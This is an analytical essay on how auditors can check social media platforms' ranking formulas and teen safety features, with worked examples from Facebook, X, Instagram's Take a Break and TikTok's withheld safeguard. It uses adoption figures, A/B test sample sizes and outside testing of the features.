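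Facebook made a small change to the formula that reduced some harms with no measured downside, two years after a much larger change that may have increased them. An auditor who looked only at the 2018 goal would have recorded a reform aimed at wellbeing and missed both the possible increase in harms and the later reduction.

### When people's judgments enter the ranking

A target can also use what people think of posts instead of what they do with them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) summarizes a workshop of 18 experts from universities, a research institute and seven major platforms. They believed that non-engagement signals could benefit platforms and society much more than they do now, but that too little data, uneven quality and complicated tradeoffs make them hard to use at scale.

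Facebook tried a safety fix in 2020. That November, Kevin Roose, Mike Isaac and Sheera Frenkel of the *New York Times* reported that the company had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. Engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would rate bad, and moved those posts down the feed.

In the first test, people saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a version that demoted more posts, but each one less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in the feed, people opened the app as often as before, and Facebook launched this second version.

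So Facebook had added a signal other than engagement to its ranking, and the feed apparently improved somewhat. But engagement determined how strong that signal could be. A reranking test on the launched version would have shown that it changed the order of posts. Only a comparison with the rejected version would show how much further the company could have gone. The *Times* didn't report the size of either effect, so it isn't clear how much safety Facebook gave up or how many visits it kept by doing so.

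YouTube made a similar change in 2019, when it began using outside evaluators' ratings of videos to train software that finds "borderline" content, such as false medical claims, and recommends it less. That December it announced that Americans were spending 70% less time watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. Marc Faddoul, Guillaume Chaslot and Hany Farid checked from outside the company by collecting YouTube's recommendations over 15 months, and found in 2020 that conspiracy videos had become about 40% less common among them. The first figure measures viewing time and the second measures recommendations, and they don't cover the same set of videos, but both suggest that the change was large. YouTube went on ranking the remaining videos as before, so this was closer to a filter than to a new target.

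### How engagement survives without its own term

If a company removes predicted viewing time from its score, the feed may still favor posts that hold people's attention, because other terms in the score predict viewing time too.

Suppose an old score adds predicted viewing time and predicted replies, which, for simplicity, vary equally among posts and have equal weight. If the correlation between them is *r*, the old score's correlation with viewing time is √((1 + *r*)/2). If the company removes viewing time, the new score is just predicted replies, so its correlation with viewing time is *r*. If *r* is 0.6, because posts with long arguments under them also take a long time to read, the correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.6, which leaves about two thirds of it.

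After a team removes viewing time from the ranking formula, tuning can restore some of the lost time spent. If launch rules still favor changes that raise time spent, engineers will find, over a series of A/B tests, weights on replies and shares that bring it back up. This can happen without anyone intending it or putting viewing time back in the formula.

A survey prediction can have the same problem. Few people answer surveys, so the company trains a model to predict everyone else's answers, mostly from their behavior. If the model learns that people usually approve of what they watch to the end, its "worth my time" score partly measures viewing time. The auditor should check how well the model predicts real survey answers for posts that people watched for equally long, because any accuracy there can't come from viewing time.

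*Code of X's Algorithm Published*, an article from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, notes that earlier versions of X's code explicitly referred to posts by Elon Musk, Republicans and Democrats. The current code doesn't, but the article argues that the model has learned similar preferences from engagement, since populist and right-wing accounts provoke a disproportionate share of reactions. This is plausible, but reading the code can't confirm it because X hasn't published what the model learned.

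Different kinds of engagement can also favor different posts. 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports on research in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that found X's feed put engagement above all else. Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, said the team had looked into why the feed conflicted with users' values and found that types of engagement are not all alike. Shifting weight from one type to another can therefore change a feed substantially, as Facebook found, even though the feed still optimizes for engagement.

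An auditor can measure how much of the old formula's effect remains by ranking the same sessions with the old formula, with the new one and at random, then comparing the average predicted viewing time of the top ten posts. Suppose it is 40 seconds under the old formula, 37 under the new one and 20 at random. Compared with random ranking, the old formula added 20 seconds and the new one adds 17, so removing the term eliminated only 15% of the effect. The company needs to keep its viewing-time model to run this test, even after it stops using the model to rank posts. The same test would help assess Meta's testimony that it doesn't tune Instagram to maximize time spent. That could be true of the formula's terms even if the feed still favors long viewing.

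### What X's published code leaves out

X's August release followed several less complete ones. When Twitter first published its code in 2023, it left out key parameters, the trained models and the data, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, an analysis from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics. A file accompanying the code did list some weights, which made a reply worth 27 retweets. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that the company updated that file soon after the release, and that platforms change their weights often. A published formula therefore describes the ranking only at the time of its release.

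On January 20, 2026, X published a new system built around a single large model. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that Musk had promised new code every four weeks, with notes on what had changed. The next major update did not come until mid-May. Hello AI's *X Just Open Sourced Its Algorithm* quotes X as saying it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature". This made the code simpler to read but less informative, because rules that engineers had once written down were now part of what the model had learned.

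The August release added the weights and the filters, and made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X's head of product said outsiders could run some of the systems themselves. But *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the release, lists several things X held back, including the trained numbers inside Phoenix, the ad auction and the way X assembles a user's history of actions. X also used the placeholder 9.99 in place of several cutoffs that decide how severe a post must be before a filter acts on it.

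| What is missing | What an outsider can't find out |
|---|---|
| The trained model | Which posts get high predictions, and so what the weights reward |
| Users' histories and candidate posts | How a real session would change without a given term |
| The filters' cutoffs | How strict a safety filter is |
| Dated settings from the live system | Whether a term in the code is switched on, and since when |

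An outsider can see that X gives a predicted report a large negative weight, but can't run the reranking test to see how many posts the term moves. The last row matters because a company could add a wellbeing term to its published code and leave it switched off. X's code contains several options that are off by default, including an alternative scoring method.

X may also not run the code it publishes. In July 2026, Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to invite third parties to check it against the live system (TechNews, *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026). Hutchinson (2026) points out in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. An auditor with access could use the published formula to recalculate scores that the live system recorded for real posts. If the results differ, the formula is incomplete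 or out of date.

Even so, auditors can learn more from what X has published than they could learn about Instagram or TikTok from public sources. Anyone can now compare its August weights with whatever it publishes next.

### What researchers want platforms to disclose

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a guide by a group of researchers and industry experts, proposes that every platform disclose the following:

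- the sources of data that go into ranking, such as engagement history, survey answers and location
- the complete list of values in the formula and their weights, for the system as a whole and not for each user
- the metrics the company uses to measure "long-term user value", meaning outcomes that match what users want on reflection
- the metrics by which it evaluates the teams that design the feed
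- the combined results of holdouts lasting at least 12 months, checked by an independent auditor

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the "main parameters" of their recommendation systems. The institute notes that the first audits under the Act showed companies interpreting the definitions very differently, and it proposes that explanations cover at least the data sources and weights.

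Publishing the team metrics may be the most useful of these proposals for the public, because people don't need technical knowledge to understand that a team earns its bonus by raising daily use. It would also help an auditor notice when a team has added a wellbeing term to its formula but managers still judge the team by its number of sessions.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025), a draft for US states, would require less detail about the weights. Companies would sort them into four groups by their importance to the system's output. Sorting by importance avoids the mistake that X's users made with reports, since a large weight on a rare event wouldn't automatically rank high. But the groups are coarse. If a formula has sixty terms, each group might hold fifteen, and a company could halve a wellbeing term's weight without moving it to another group. If five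 terms decide nearly all of the order, a term could be in the top group and still hardly affect the ranking.

The bill goes beyond disclosure by requiring feeds to maximize long-term user value by default. Companies must measure that value from what users tell them through surveys or settings, or from predictions of survey answers. Clicks, comments, likes and viewing time don't count. Facebook's points for meaningful social interactions would therefore fail the test, whatever the company called them. But a model that predicts survey answers mostly from viewing time might pass, so a regulator would still need to check the model's inputs and training labels.

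*Fixing Recommender Systems*, a brief from the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon, asks for those details. It calls for regulators, auditors and independent researchers to receive each model's input features, training data, labeling process and loss function (the quantity that training reduces). This list is closer to what an auditor needs, but it leaves out the records of real sessions that the reranking test requires.

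Publishing a ranking formula can help people game it, an objection that companies can raise and a risk that the Knight First Amendment Institute names. Spammers who know that a copied link carries forty times the weight of a like will try to get links copied. This is a reason to withhold some details from the public, such as the exact cutoffs of a spam filter, but not from an auditor who is bound to secrecy. The auditor can publish the number of positions that changed without revealing any weights.

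## Measure what the fix does across all users

A reranking test can show that a fix changes what people see, but not what happens to them afterwards. To find out whether the harm fell, an auditor has to add up the effect on everyone who uses the product, including people who never switched the fix on and people who got around it:

average reduction in harm per user = *a* × *e* − *c* − *s*

Here *a* is the share of all users who have the fix in use, and *e* is how much it reduces harm for each of them if they don't otherwise change their behavior. The other two terms are the harm that comes back, averaged over all users. Some comes back through compensation (*c*), when people use the same product differently, as smokers did, and some through substitution (*s*), when they move to another product or account.

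### Instagram's break reminder

Instagram introduced Take a Break in 2021. The feature suggested a ten-minute pause once a teenager had been scrolling for a set time. It was off by default until late 2024.

Suppose, generously, that the reminder saved ten minutes a day for each teen who had it on, and that 0.4% of teens did. The average teen would then save 0.04 minutes, or 2.4 seconds, a day. If teens spend half of that time returning later in the evening or using another app, the saving falls to about one second.

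Now suppose Instagram had turned the reminder on by default and 90% of teens left it on. People who seek out a reminder are more likely to follow it, so assume it works only a fifth as well on everyone else.

| Version | Share with it on (*a*) | Minutes saved for each (*e*) | Saved before any comes back | Left if half comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 0.4% | 10 | 2.4 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
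| Default | 90% | 2 | 108 seconds | 54 seconds |

The default saves 45 times as much time, even with a much weaker effect on each person. It would do no better than the opt-in version only if it saved each teen who kept it on less than three seconds a day. Minutes are only a stand-in for the harm, so if the complaint is about lost sleep, the same calculation should use hours of sleep.

### Four adoption figures for one tool

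The evidence against Meta contains at least four figures for how many teens used Take a Break. The Next Web reports two from former Meta data scientist George Volichenko's testimony. Chapman and Steinberg take a third from a plaintiffs' filing. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports the fourth, from an internal document that the states showed Mosseri in court.

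| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 0.165% | Teens who switched the reminder on and then took the break |
| 0.2% | Take-up in a later review, or about two in every 1,000 weekly teen users |
| 0.4% | Teens who switched it on |
| 1.8% | Teens who "used" it at one point |

Most of the gap between 0.165% and 0.4% is there because some teens switched the reminder on but didn't take a break. If both figures describe the same teens in the same period, about four in ten of those who switched it on took one. The 1.8% is harder to explain. It may count everyone who had ever tried the tool, or it may come from a different month. The document's date and definition would show which.

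Which group you use for *a* matters less than matching *e* to that group. If *a* is the 0.165% who took a break, *e* should be the time those people saved. If *a* is the 0.4% who switched it on, *e* has to be an average that includes people who ignored the prompt. Multiplying the 1.8% by the time saved among people who took breaks would overstate the benefit about elevenfold.

Mosseri's "more than 90%" was a share of the teens who had switched the reminder on. Out of 100,000 teens, about 400 switched it on, more than 360 of them left it on, and about 165 took a break. You would expect a high share among people who had gone into their settings to find the tool.

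In court, Mosseri agreed that parents had no way to know how few teens used the reminder and that Meta had never disclosed the figure, but he denied hiding safety information from the public (Yu, Schulze and Najib, 2026, *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial*).

Volichenko conceded that two teens in a thousand is still hundreds of thousands of people, which must be a worldwide count. According to one Meta document, 1.5 million US teens are 11.7% of Instagram's US teen users. That implies about 13 million US teen users, and two in a thousand of them is about 26,000.

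Volichenko also agreed that the reminder wouldn't suit every teen. Someone who opens the app many times a day can have a problem without scrolling long enough to trigger the reminder. This partly excuses the low adoption, but it also limits how much good the reminder could do. Meta's signs of problematic late-night use include many sessions of under 15 seconds and reopening the app within ten minutes of closing it, and a timer for long sessions would miss both.

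### The default that Meta turned down

The default that Meta rejected because of its effect on core metrics would have covered only new users joining at 13. Volichenko's team proposed this narrow version because it thought a default for all teens was unrealistic (MLex, 2026). *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that the core metrics measured how long and how often people use Meta's products.

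Before launch, Meta forecast that 99% of teens wouldn't use the opt-in version, and it expected no "ecosystem impact" on time spent, revenue or views of Stories. Yet Volichenko described "a lot of fear" that a default would cause large declines. A reminder that everyone ignores wouldn't cause declines, however many people have it, so managers with that fear must have expected the default to change what teens did. They may have expected teens to take breaks, or to get annoyed and leave. An A/B test of the default would have shown which happened, but Volichenko's reported account doesn't include a test result.

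He also said his manager told him not to worry about low adoption, because the team existed partly to protect Meta from lawsuits. This is one man's memory of a conversation, so the team's written targets would be better evidence, especially since he testified that the team had reached its goal.

Meta made the reminder a default in late 2024, when it introduced separate accounts for teens. Mosseri said this made the earlier low uptake "entirely moot." Colorado's lawyer replied that the states had already sued by then. The Next Web's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram's Take a Break feature helped less* summarizes the states' theory that Meta found its tools didn't work, kept quiet, and shipped the effective version only under legal pressure. The trial was about what teens got between 2021 and 2024 and what Meta told their parents, and the new default doesn't change either. But an auditor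 of today's Instagram should use today's *a*, which is far higher.

Meta said in 2025 that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 keep the default restrictions on. That figure covers a whole package of settings, and users under 16 need a parent's consent to turn them off, so it shows little about whether they want the reminder, and it doesn't show whether they obey it. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer and the states' first witness, told the jury that users could snooze the reminder. Most TikTok users skipped its break videos within five seconds. Now that adoption is high, the number to ask Meta for is *e*, starting with the share of reminders that lead to a break.

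### How to read an A/B test

An auditor should compare everyone the company offered the fix with everyone it didn't, whether or not they used it. Comparing teens who switched the reminder on with teens who left it off would be misleading, because those who wanted to cut down might have done so anyway. The comparison across all users measures *a* × *e* in one number. It already includes compensation on the same account, because the log counts minutes that teens make up later in the evening, so an auditor shouldn't subtract those again.

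But when few people use a tool, its effect across all users is too small to detect. By a common rule of thumb, each group in a test needs about 16σ²/δ² people, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose σ is 60 minutes of daily use. Detecting the opt-in reminder's 0.04-minute effect would take 36 million teens in each group, more than Instagram has in the United States, while detecting the default's 1.8-minute effect would take about 18,000. A company's report that an opt-in tool had "no significant effect" may mean only that hardly anyone switched it on.

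The outcome a test measures matters as much as its sample. Product teams already track time spent, daily users and revenue, so these are the easiest results to report, but even a perfectly run test of revenue can't show whether teens slept more. The auditor should check whether the company collected the measurement chosen when tracing the harm pathway. Without it, the test can't show whether the fix worked, no matter how many people it included.

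Averages also hide what happens to the people most at risk. According to an undated Meta document, 407,000 US teens spent more than 28 hours a week on Instagram, which is roughly 3% of the 13 million. A fix that took an hour a day off their use and left everyone else alone would lower the average by 1.9 minutes. A fix that took 1.9 minutes off everyone would lower the average by the same amount, but would do very little for someone on the app four hours a day. The company should report heavy users separately, and sort people by how much they used the product before the test. If it sorts them afterwards, anyone who cut back drops out of the heavy group, and the fix looks useless for those who remain.

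Short tests can overstate or understate a fix's benefits. People learn to dismiss prompts, so the benefit of a reminder can fade. If a reminder saves five minutes a day in its first week and half as much in each week after that, a two-week test will show an average saving of 3.75 minutes a day, but by the eighth week the saving is about two seconds. Other benefits, such as better sleep or a feed that adapts to a user's new habits, build up slowly. To measure these longer-term effects, a company can launch the fix but keep a holdout, a random group that goes without it for months.

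Most tests miss substitution because a company's logs cover only its own apps. A test can miss it even within one app. A plaintiffs' expert says that Instagram's account switcher let teens move to a second account, out of reach of parental controls on the first. If a test assigns accounts rather than people to groups, the second account may not have the fix. The company should assign people to groups and add up each person's use across accounts, then ask a sample of them to share their phones' screen-time reports, which include rival apps.

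### The safeguard TikTok withheld

When a fix is meant to protect people, a holdout leaves some of them without that protection. In December 2021, TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending long runs of similar videos on subjects such as extreme dieting, sadness and breakups. It had said that such videos might be fine singly but "problematic if viewed in clusters", as quoted in Tubefilter's *Senators question TikTok over algorithm experiment that denied users protection*. TikTok didn't tell the public that it would keep 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, on the old recommendations.

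Bloomberg disclosed the experiment in August 2026, based on a confidential TikTok document written in March 2023. According to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*, the test ran for up to a year, and TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed made the app less "sticky". The document, quoted in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026), describes choosing how many users to affect as "a delicate balance" between safety and the ability to measure daily active users and core metrics. The control group included minors, one of whom, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in February 2022. This kind of test compares groups, so it can't show whether the safeguard would have prevented any one death.

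Published accounts describe the engagement metrics but not the test results or whether the safeguard reduced the runs of similar videos. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked TikTok for both in a letter released by Blackburn's office (2026). They also asked whether TikTok had assessed the risk to minors beforehand, and whether it had ever dropped a safety feature because of its effect on growth.

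TikTok said the test was routine and that it has since refined its testing. In a court filing, it confirmed that some users in its tests may keep "the original experience" but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them. New York's attorney general, who is suing the company, says it does, according to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026). Whether the control group was less safe depends partly on the comparison. Its members were no worse off than the month before, but if the safeguard worked, they were worse off than the other 90%. If it didn't work, they lost nothing, but TikTok had announced a protection that had no effect. The exposure results would show whether the safeguard worked.

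TikTok's best defense is that nobody knows whether a safeguard works until someone tests it. That justifies a control group, but not one of 15 million. If daily use has a standard deviation of 60 minutes, a group that size could reveal a change of about three seconds a day, while a group of 150,000 could reveal a change of 26 seconds. A company watching its ad revenue might care about three seconds, but it needs far less precision to see whether people are getting fewer consecutive videos about sadness. A very large group would help measure rare and severe injuries, but the risk of those injuries is also the best reason not to withhold the safeguard.

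TikTok's own reviewers recommended a control group of under 1% and a test of seven days. A former leader of its trust and safety team told Bloomberg that the group should also have excluded minors and suicide videos. These limits would protect people but weaken the evidence, because a week is too short to measure slow effects, and without minors in the control group the company can't measure how the safeguard affects them. As a compromise, the company could give everyone the fix within a few weeks, in random order, and compare those who have it with those still waiting. It could also test a weaker version against a stronger one, so that everyone has some protection. In either case, it should monitor harm throughout and stop the test if one group does clearly worse, as doctors do in drug trials.

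Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* asks whether TikTok would have withdrawn the safeguard if its metrics had fallen. The test plan should show this. If a drop in daily users would have triggered a rollback, then the holdout was a continuation of the launch decision, and TikTok could still put engagement ahead of safety.

New York also alleges that TikTok ran placebo tests in 2023, according to Jones (2026) in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*. In the alleged tests, thousands of users tried to reset their recommendations with a tool called Algo Refresh, and some got a version that did nothing. The state says TikTok compared the groups' time on the site and the effect on ad revenue. A product manager had objected that the feature was about "transparency and control", which a placebo group "completely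 conflicts with". TikTok, which has broadly denied New York's allegations, replied that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features.

The design has a statistical advantage because everyone in the test has chosen the tool, so the result isn't diluted by people who never wanted it. For a tool that saves ten minutes a day, the rule of thumb gives fewer than 600 people per group, instead of the 36 million needed when only 0.4% adopt it. But the company gets this precision by deceiving people who have just asked for help. It could get nearly the same evidence by telling some of them that the reset will start in a week.

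### Project Mercury

These tests all measure what a fix does. An auditor may also need to know whether using the product causes the harm, and surveys that compare heavy users with light ones can't show that. In Oakland, the states' expert Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, testified that heavy social media use causes mental health problems in teens. Meta's lawyer pointed out that in one of her charts, boys who used no social media were unhappier than boys who used it for up to five hours a day. Perhaps boys with few friends both avoid social media and feel unhappy, and the chart can't rule that out.

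Twenge said it would be unethical to make teens use social media more to see whether it hurt them, but researchers can ask people to stop. Meta did this in 2020 in a study called Project Mercury, according to internal documents cited by US school districts suing the company. Working with the market research firm Nielsen, Meta asked selected users to deactivate Facebook for a week and surveyed them. TechSpot reports that those who stopped said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less unfavorably with others.

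Meta then ended the project without publishing the results. Internally, the company questioned the study's validity and attributed the findings to negative press about social media. At least one researcher disagreed, arguing that the study pointed to a causal effect on social comparison. Staff also compared Meta's handling of the data to tobacco companies obscuring evidence about cigarettes. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone says the company abandoned the study because its method was flawed.

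The methodological objection is serious. People know whether they have deactivated Facebook, so a placebo is impossible. Those who have read that social media makes people miserable may expect to feel better and say they do. A week is also short, and the published accounts omit the number of participants, the size of the effects, and how Meta chose who would stop.

But Meta must have known before the study began that participants would know they had quit. An auditor should ask why Meta ran the study at all if this flaw was bad enough to discard the results, and whether anyone wrote the objection down before seeing them. Meta could also have asked a second group to give up a different app for a week, to see how much of the improvement came from expecting to improve. Or it could have measured sleep with phones or wristbands instead of self-reports.

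In a longer experiment, outside economists Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They published the results in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. Wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Those who quit gained about an hour a day and also spent less time on other social media, so switching to other platforms didn't undo the change here. The participants were adults, and their expectations may have affected the results, as in Mercury. The study makes the direction of Mercury's result more believable but suggests that the average effect is small. Neither study shows what a fix such as a break reminder would do, because that is a much smaller change than quitting.

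### Ask people what happened to them

Time spent is a poor measure of many harms because an hour of use can be good or bad for the user. When Meta surveyed Instagram users in nine countries, 38% felt they had spent more time on the app than they liked, and nearly 20% said they had a problem controlling their time. Zuckerberg's assumption that people do more of what they find valuable is wrong for at least some of these users, and Meta couldn't have learned that from a log of their minutes.

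Other injuries barely affect how much time people spend in an app. Suppose a company stops most strangers from messaging teens, and the share of teens who receive an unwanted sexual advance in a week falls from 13% to 9%. Time spent might not change, or might even rise because the app has become more pleasant. A test that tracked only engagement would miss the benefit.

Béjar helped develop a survey of this kind as a consultant at Instagram. In November 2023, Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that one in eight users under 16 said they had received an unwanted sexual advance on Instagram in the previous seven days. Users were also about 100 times as likely to say they had seen bullying in the past week as Instagram's own prevalence figures implied. Meta replied that surveys like these had led it to build features such as warnings on hurtful comments.

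Part of the gap arises because prevalence is a share of views, while the survey counts people. If bullying makes up 0.05% of views and each teen sees 2,000 posts a week, teens will see an average of one bullying post a week. If those posts reach teens at random, about 63% of teens will see at least one that week. The company can then truthfully report that 99.95% of views are free of bullying, although most of its teenage users have seen some. Survey answers also include cruel messages that prevalence leaves out because they don't break the company's rules.

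For an audit, the company should put the same questions to the groups with and without the fix. "Has anyone on Instagram sent you an unwanted sexual advance in the last seven days?" is better than "Do you feel safe on Instagram?", because people's general opinion of the company is less likely to affect their answers. To detect a fall from 13% to 12%, the company would need about 17,000 answers per group. If 5% of people respond, that means inviting 340,000 in each group, which a platform of Instagram's size can easily do. Asking about all apps as well as Instagram would show whether the harm had moved elsewhere.

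Surveys have their own biases. A lesson on recognizing bullying could make more teens report it even as bullying declines, so the questions should describe events instead of using labels such as "bullying". People who have had bad experiences may be more willing to answer, or may already have stopped using the app. According to a plaintiffs' expert, TikTok did research on people who had stopped using its app, and half cited managing their time as an issue, while 23% said they had spent too much time on it. A survey shown only inside the app would not reach people who have left, so the company should send the survey to everyone who was in the test at the start, including those who have since deleted the app.

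## Test the product from outside

The experiments and surveys described so far need the company's cooperation. Someone without it, such as a journalist, a parents' group or a regulator at the start of a case, can still open the app and check the company's public claims one by one. They can also set up test accounts to see what the product shows a given kind of user, and ask real users to donate records of what they saw.

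### Turn each claim into a test

Press releases are the easiest company records to get. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (Ma, Geissler and colleagues, 2026) examined 352 press releases and safety articles that YouTube, TikTok, Meta and Snapchat published between 2019 and 2024. It found three common problems: some announcements didn't match the features users actually had, some didn't explain clearly how a feature worked, and many gave no evidence that it reduced the risk.

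A vague claim can't fail a test, so the auditor has to rewrite it as a prediction that names the user, the trigger and the result. In January 2024, for example, Meta announced that teens who spent more than ten minutes on part of Instagram late at night would see a prompt to close the app. The auditor can test this by opening a teen account at 11 p.m., scrolling through Reels (Instagram's short videos) for 15 minutes and recording the screen. If no prompt appears after several attempts, either the feature is missing or it has a condition that Meta didn't mention.

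If the prompt does appear, the test still can't show whether a teenager would put the phone down. That takes data from real users.

### 47 safety tools on Instagram

Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) checked Instagram's claims this way. Fairplay, a US children's advocacy group, worked with two organizations founded by bereaved parents and with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research project at New York University and Northeastern University. Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineering director who later testified for the states in Oakland, also contributed.

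Meta's website listed 53 announcements about Instagram safety features. The testers left out four they didn't consider safety features and two they could test only by uploading harmful content. For each of the other 47, they wrote a scenario involving a teen using the app normally, a teen trying to get around a restriction, or an adult trying to reach a teen. They set up teen, parent and adult accounts on iPhones, left the teen accounts on their default settings, and recorded what happened. Béjar ran the first round in March 2025, and he and the university researchers ran another in June and July.

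A tool got a red grade if Instagram had removed it, or if a user could get around it by accident or with less than three minutes' effort. It got a yellow grade if it worked but had an important limitation, such as being off by default. To get a green grade, a tool was supposed to work, be on by default and prevent harm rather than just reduce it.

| Type of tool | Tested | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
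| Contact and bullying | 24 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Sensitive content | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Time spent | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Age checks and account settings | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 47 | 30 | 9 | 8 |

In one test, a teen account sent another a message that contained a sexist insult and told the recipient to kill themselves. Instagram neither hid the message nor warned anyone. The late-night prompts never appeared. But Instagram did mute notifications in Quiet Mode and require parents to approve changes to a younger teen's settings. In March, an adult could message a teen who didn't follow them, four years after Meta said it had stopped this. Meta had fixed the problem by June, so results like these need to include the date of the test.

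The three-minute rule is strict because a safety feature can get a red grade for being easy to bypass, even if it protects people who don't try to bypass it. The rule makes more sense for a block on searches about self-harm, because the teenagers it should protect are the ones most likely to try another spelling. A few grades also look unfair. The testers marked Take a Break as red because it had disappeared from the settings, although Teen Accounts came with a 60-minute reminder by default. Another red grade appears to cover a tool for resetting recommendations, which the testers say they didn't test. The total of 30 is therefore open to argument, but the failures of the search blocks and bullying filters are harder to dismiss.

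Béjar also had a stake in the result. He had criticized Meta before the US Senate in 2023, and NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) calls him a "linchpin witness" for the states. In court he made some of the same criticisms as the study. According to Ortutay, he compared Take a Break to an airbag that drivers have to turn on every time they get in the car. His involvement is a good reason to repeat the tests, which anyone with a couple of phones can do. Horwitz, by then at Reuters, repeated some of them and got similar results. Using a teen account, he found anorexia content by typing a banned phrase without the space between its words. He also saw internal documents in which safety staff warned that Meta had failed to maintain its systems for detecting eating-disorder and self-harm posts.

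Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the study misleading and said that teens with these protections had seen fewer sensitive posts, got fewer unwanted approaches and used Instagram less at night. The study can't refute this, because the testers didn't measure how often teens saw harmful posts or got unwanted messages. A filter that misses obvious insults could still catch half of all abuse. The 5Rights Foundation (2025) describes the same limit in its own test of Teen Accounts, saying that such findings show what can reasonably happen and not what always happens. But Stone's reported statement contains no figures, so nobody outside Meta could use it to check his claim.

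### Four platforms in 2026

In June 2026, the Cybersafety Research Center, a joint initiative of New York University and Northeastern, published a broader study called *Broken, Buried, or Missing*. Its researchers asked whether each feature works as described and whether a child can realistically use it, according to their summary for the Social Science Research Council. Only 35 of 86 features passed on both counts. Duffy, in *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working*, gives the failure rates:

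| Platform | Features tested | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 11 | 73% |
| Instagram | 29 | 66% |
| YouTube | 22 | 55% |
| TikTok | 24 | 50% |

Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* divides the 51 failures into 34 broken features, nine that the researchers couldn't trigger, and eight that children would struggle to find or set up. All the features meant to stop bullying failed, as did two thirds of those meant to curb compulsive use.

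The companies disputed many of the results, partly over what they had promised. The researchers couldn't trigger Instagram's prompt to reconsider a hurtful comment, and Meta replied that the prompt isn't supposed to appear when the two people follow each other. Instagram stops adults from starting conversations with teens who don't follow them, but if the teen writes first, the adult can reply freely. The researchers counted this as a weakness, while Meta said the teen had chosen to connect. In both cases the auditor should quote the original promise and check whether it included the exception. If it didn't, the feature may do less than the company promised even if it works as designed.

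Meta also said the researchers may have seen no warning screens for sensitive posts because their accounts encountered no sensitive posts. This is a fair objection to any test that finds nothing. To answer it, testers need to try a case that should definitely trigger the feature. Fairplay's group did this for the bullying filters by sending harassing phrases that Meta had used in a press release to promote the filters.

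Laura Edelson, the Northeastern computer scientist who led the 2026 research, said the features that worked best made the safest experience the default or removed a risky service. For example, TikTok's version for children under 13 has no messaging or search. But LSE's *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change* reports that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat have been moving from protective defaults toward tools such as parental controls.

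### How much harmful content do test accounts see?

Testers have to record the feed to find out how much harmful content reaches a teenager, because counting broken features doesn't show this. In Accountable Tech's *Scary Feeds*, five volunteers aged 18 to 22 ran teen accounts for two weeks and followed mainstream accounts about health, fitness and dieting. Meta told the Star Tribune that the volunteers had flagged only 61 posts, less than 0.3% of what they had probably seen, and that some of those posts were unobjectionable.

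That small percentage still amounts to 61 posts across five accounts over 14 days, almost one per account per day. Five accounts are too few to estimate what teens in general see, and new accounts may get different feeds from old ones. But Meta's own figure is consistent with a teenager seeing a troubling post nearly every day.

In June 2026 Meta published results from a larger assessment by Alice, an online safety firm formerly called ActiveFence. Alice compared Instagram's Teen Accounts with an unnamed competitor and with movies rated 13+. According to Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026), accounts on the default setting saw 68% less mature content than the competitor's teen accounts. PPC Land (2026) reports that the figure was 96% for a stricter setting.

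Alice also looked for weaknesses and found two. Instagram's limits on contact with accounts that regularly post inappropriate material had some gaps, and its rules didn't cover "car surfing", in which people ride on the outside of moving cars. Meta changed both. Alice then retested the contact limits and found that the changes worked. An auditor should count this in Meta's favor.

The 68% figure is less useful because it compares Instagram with a competitor, not with Instagram before the fix. It also doesn't measure how much mature content teens still see. If 10% of the competitor's posts were mature, Instagram's share would be 3.2%, or about nine posts a day for a teen who sees 290. If the competitor's share were 1%, the same teen would see about one mature post a day on Instagram.

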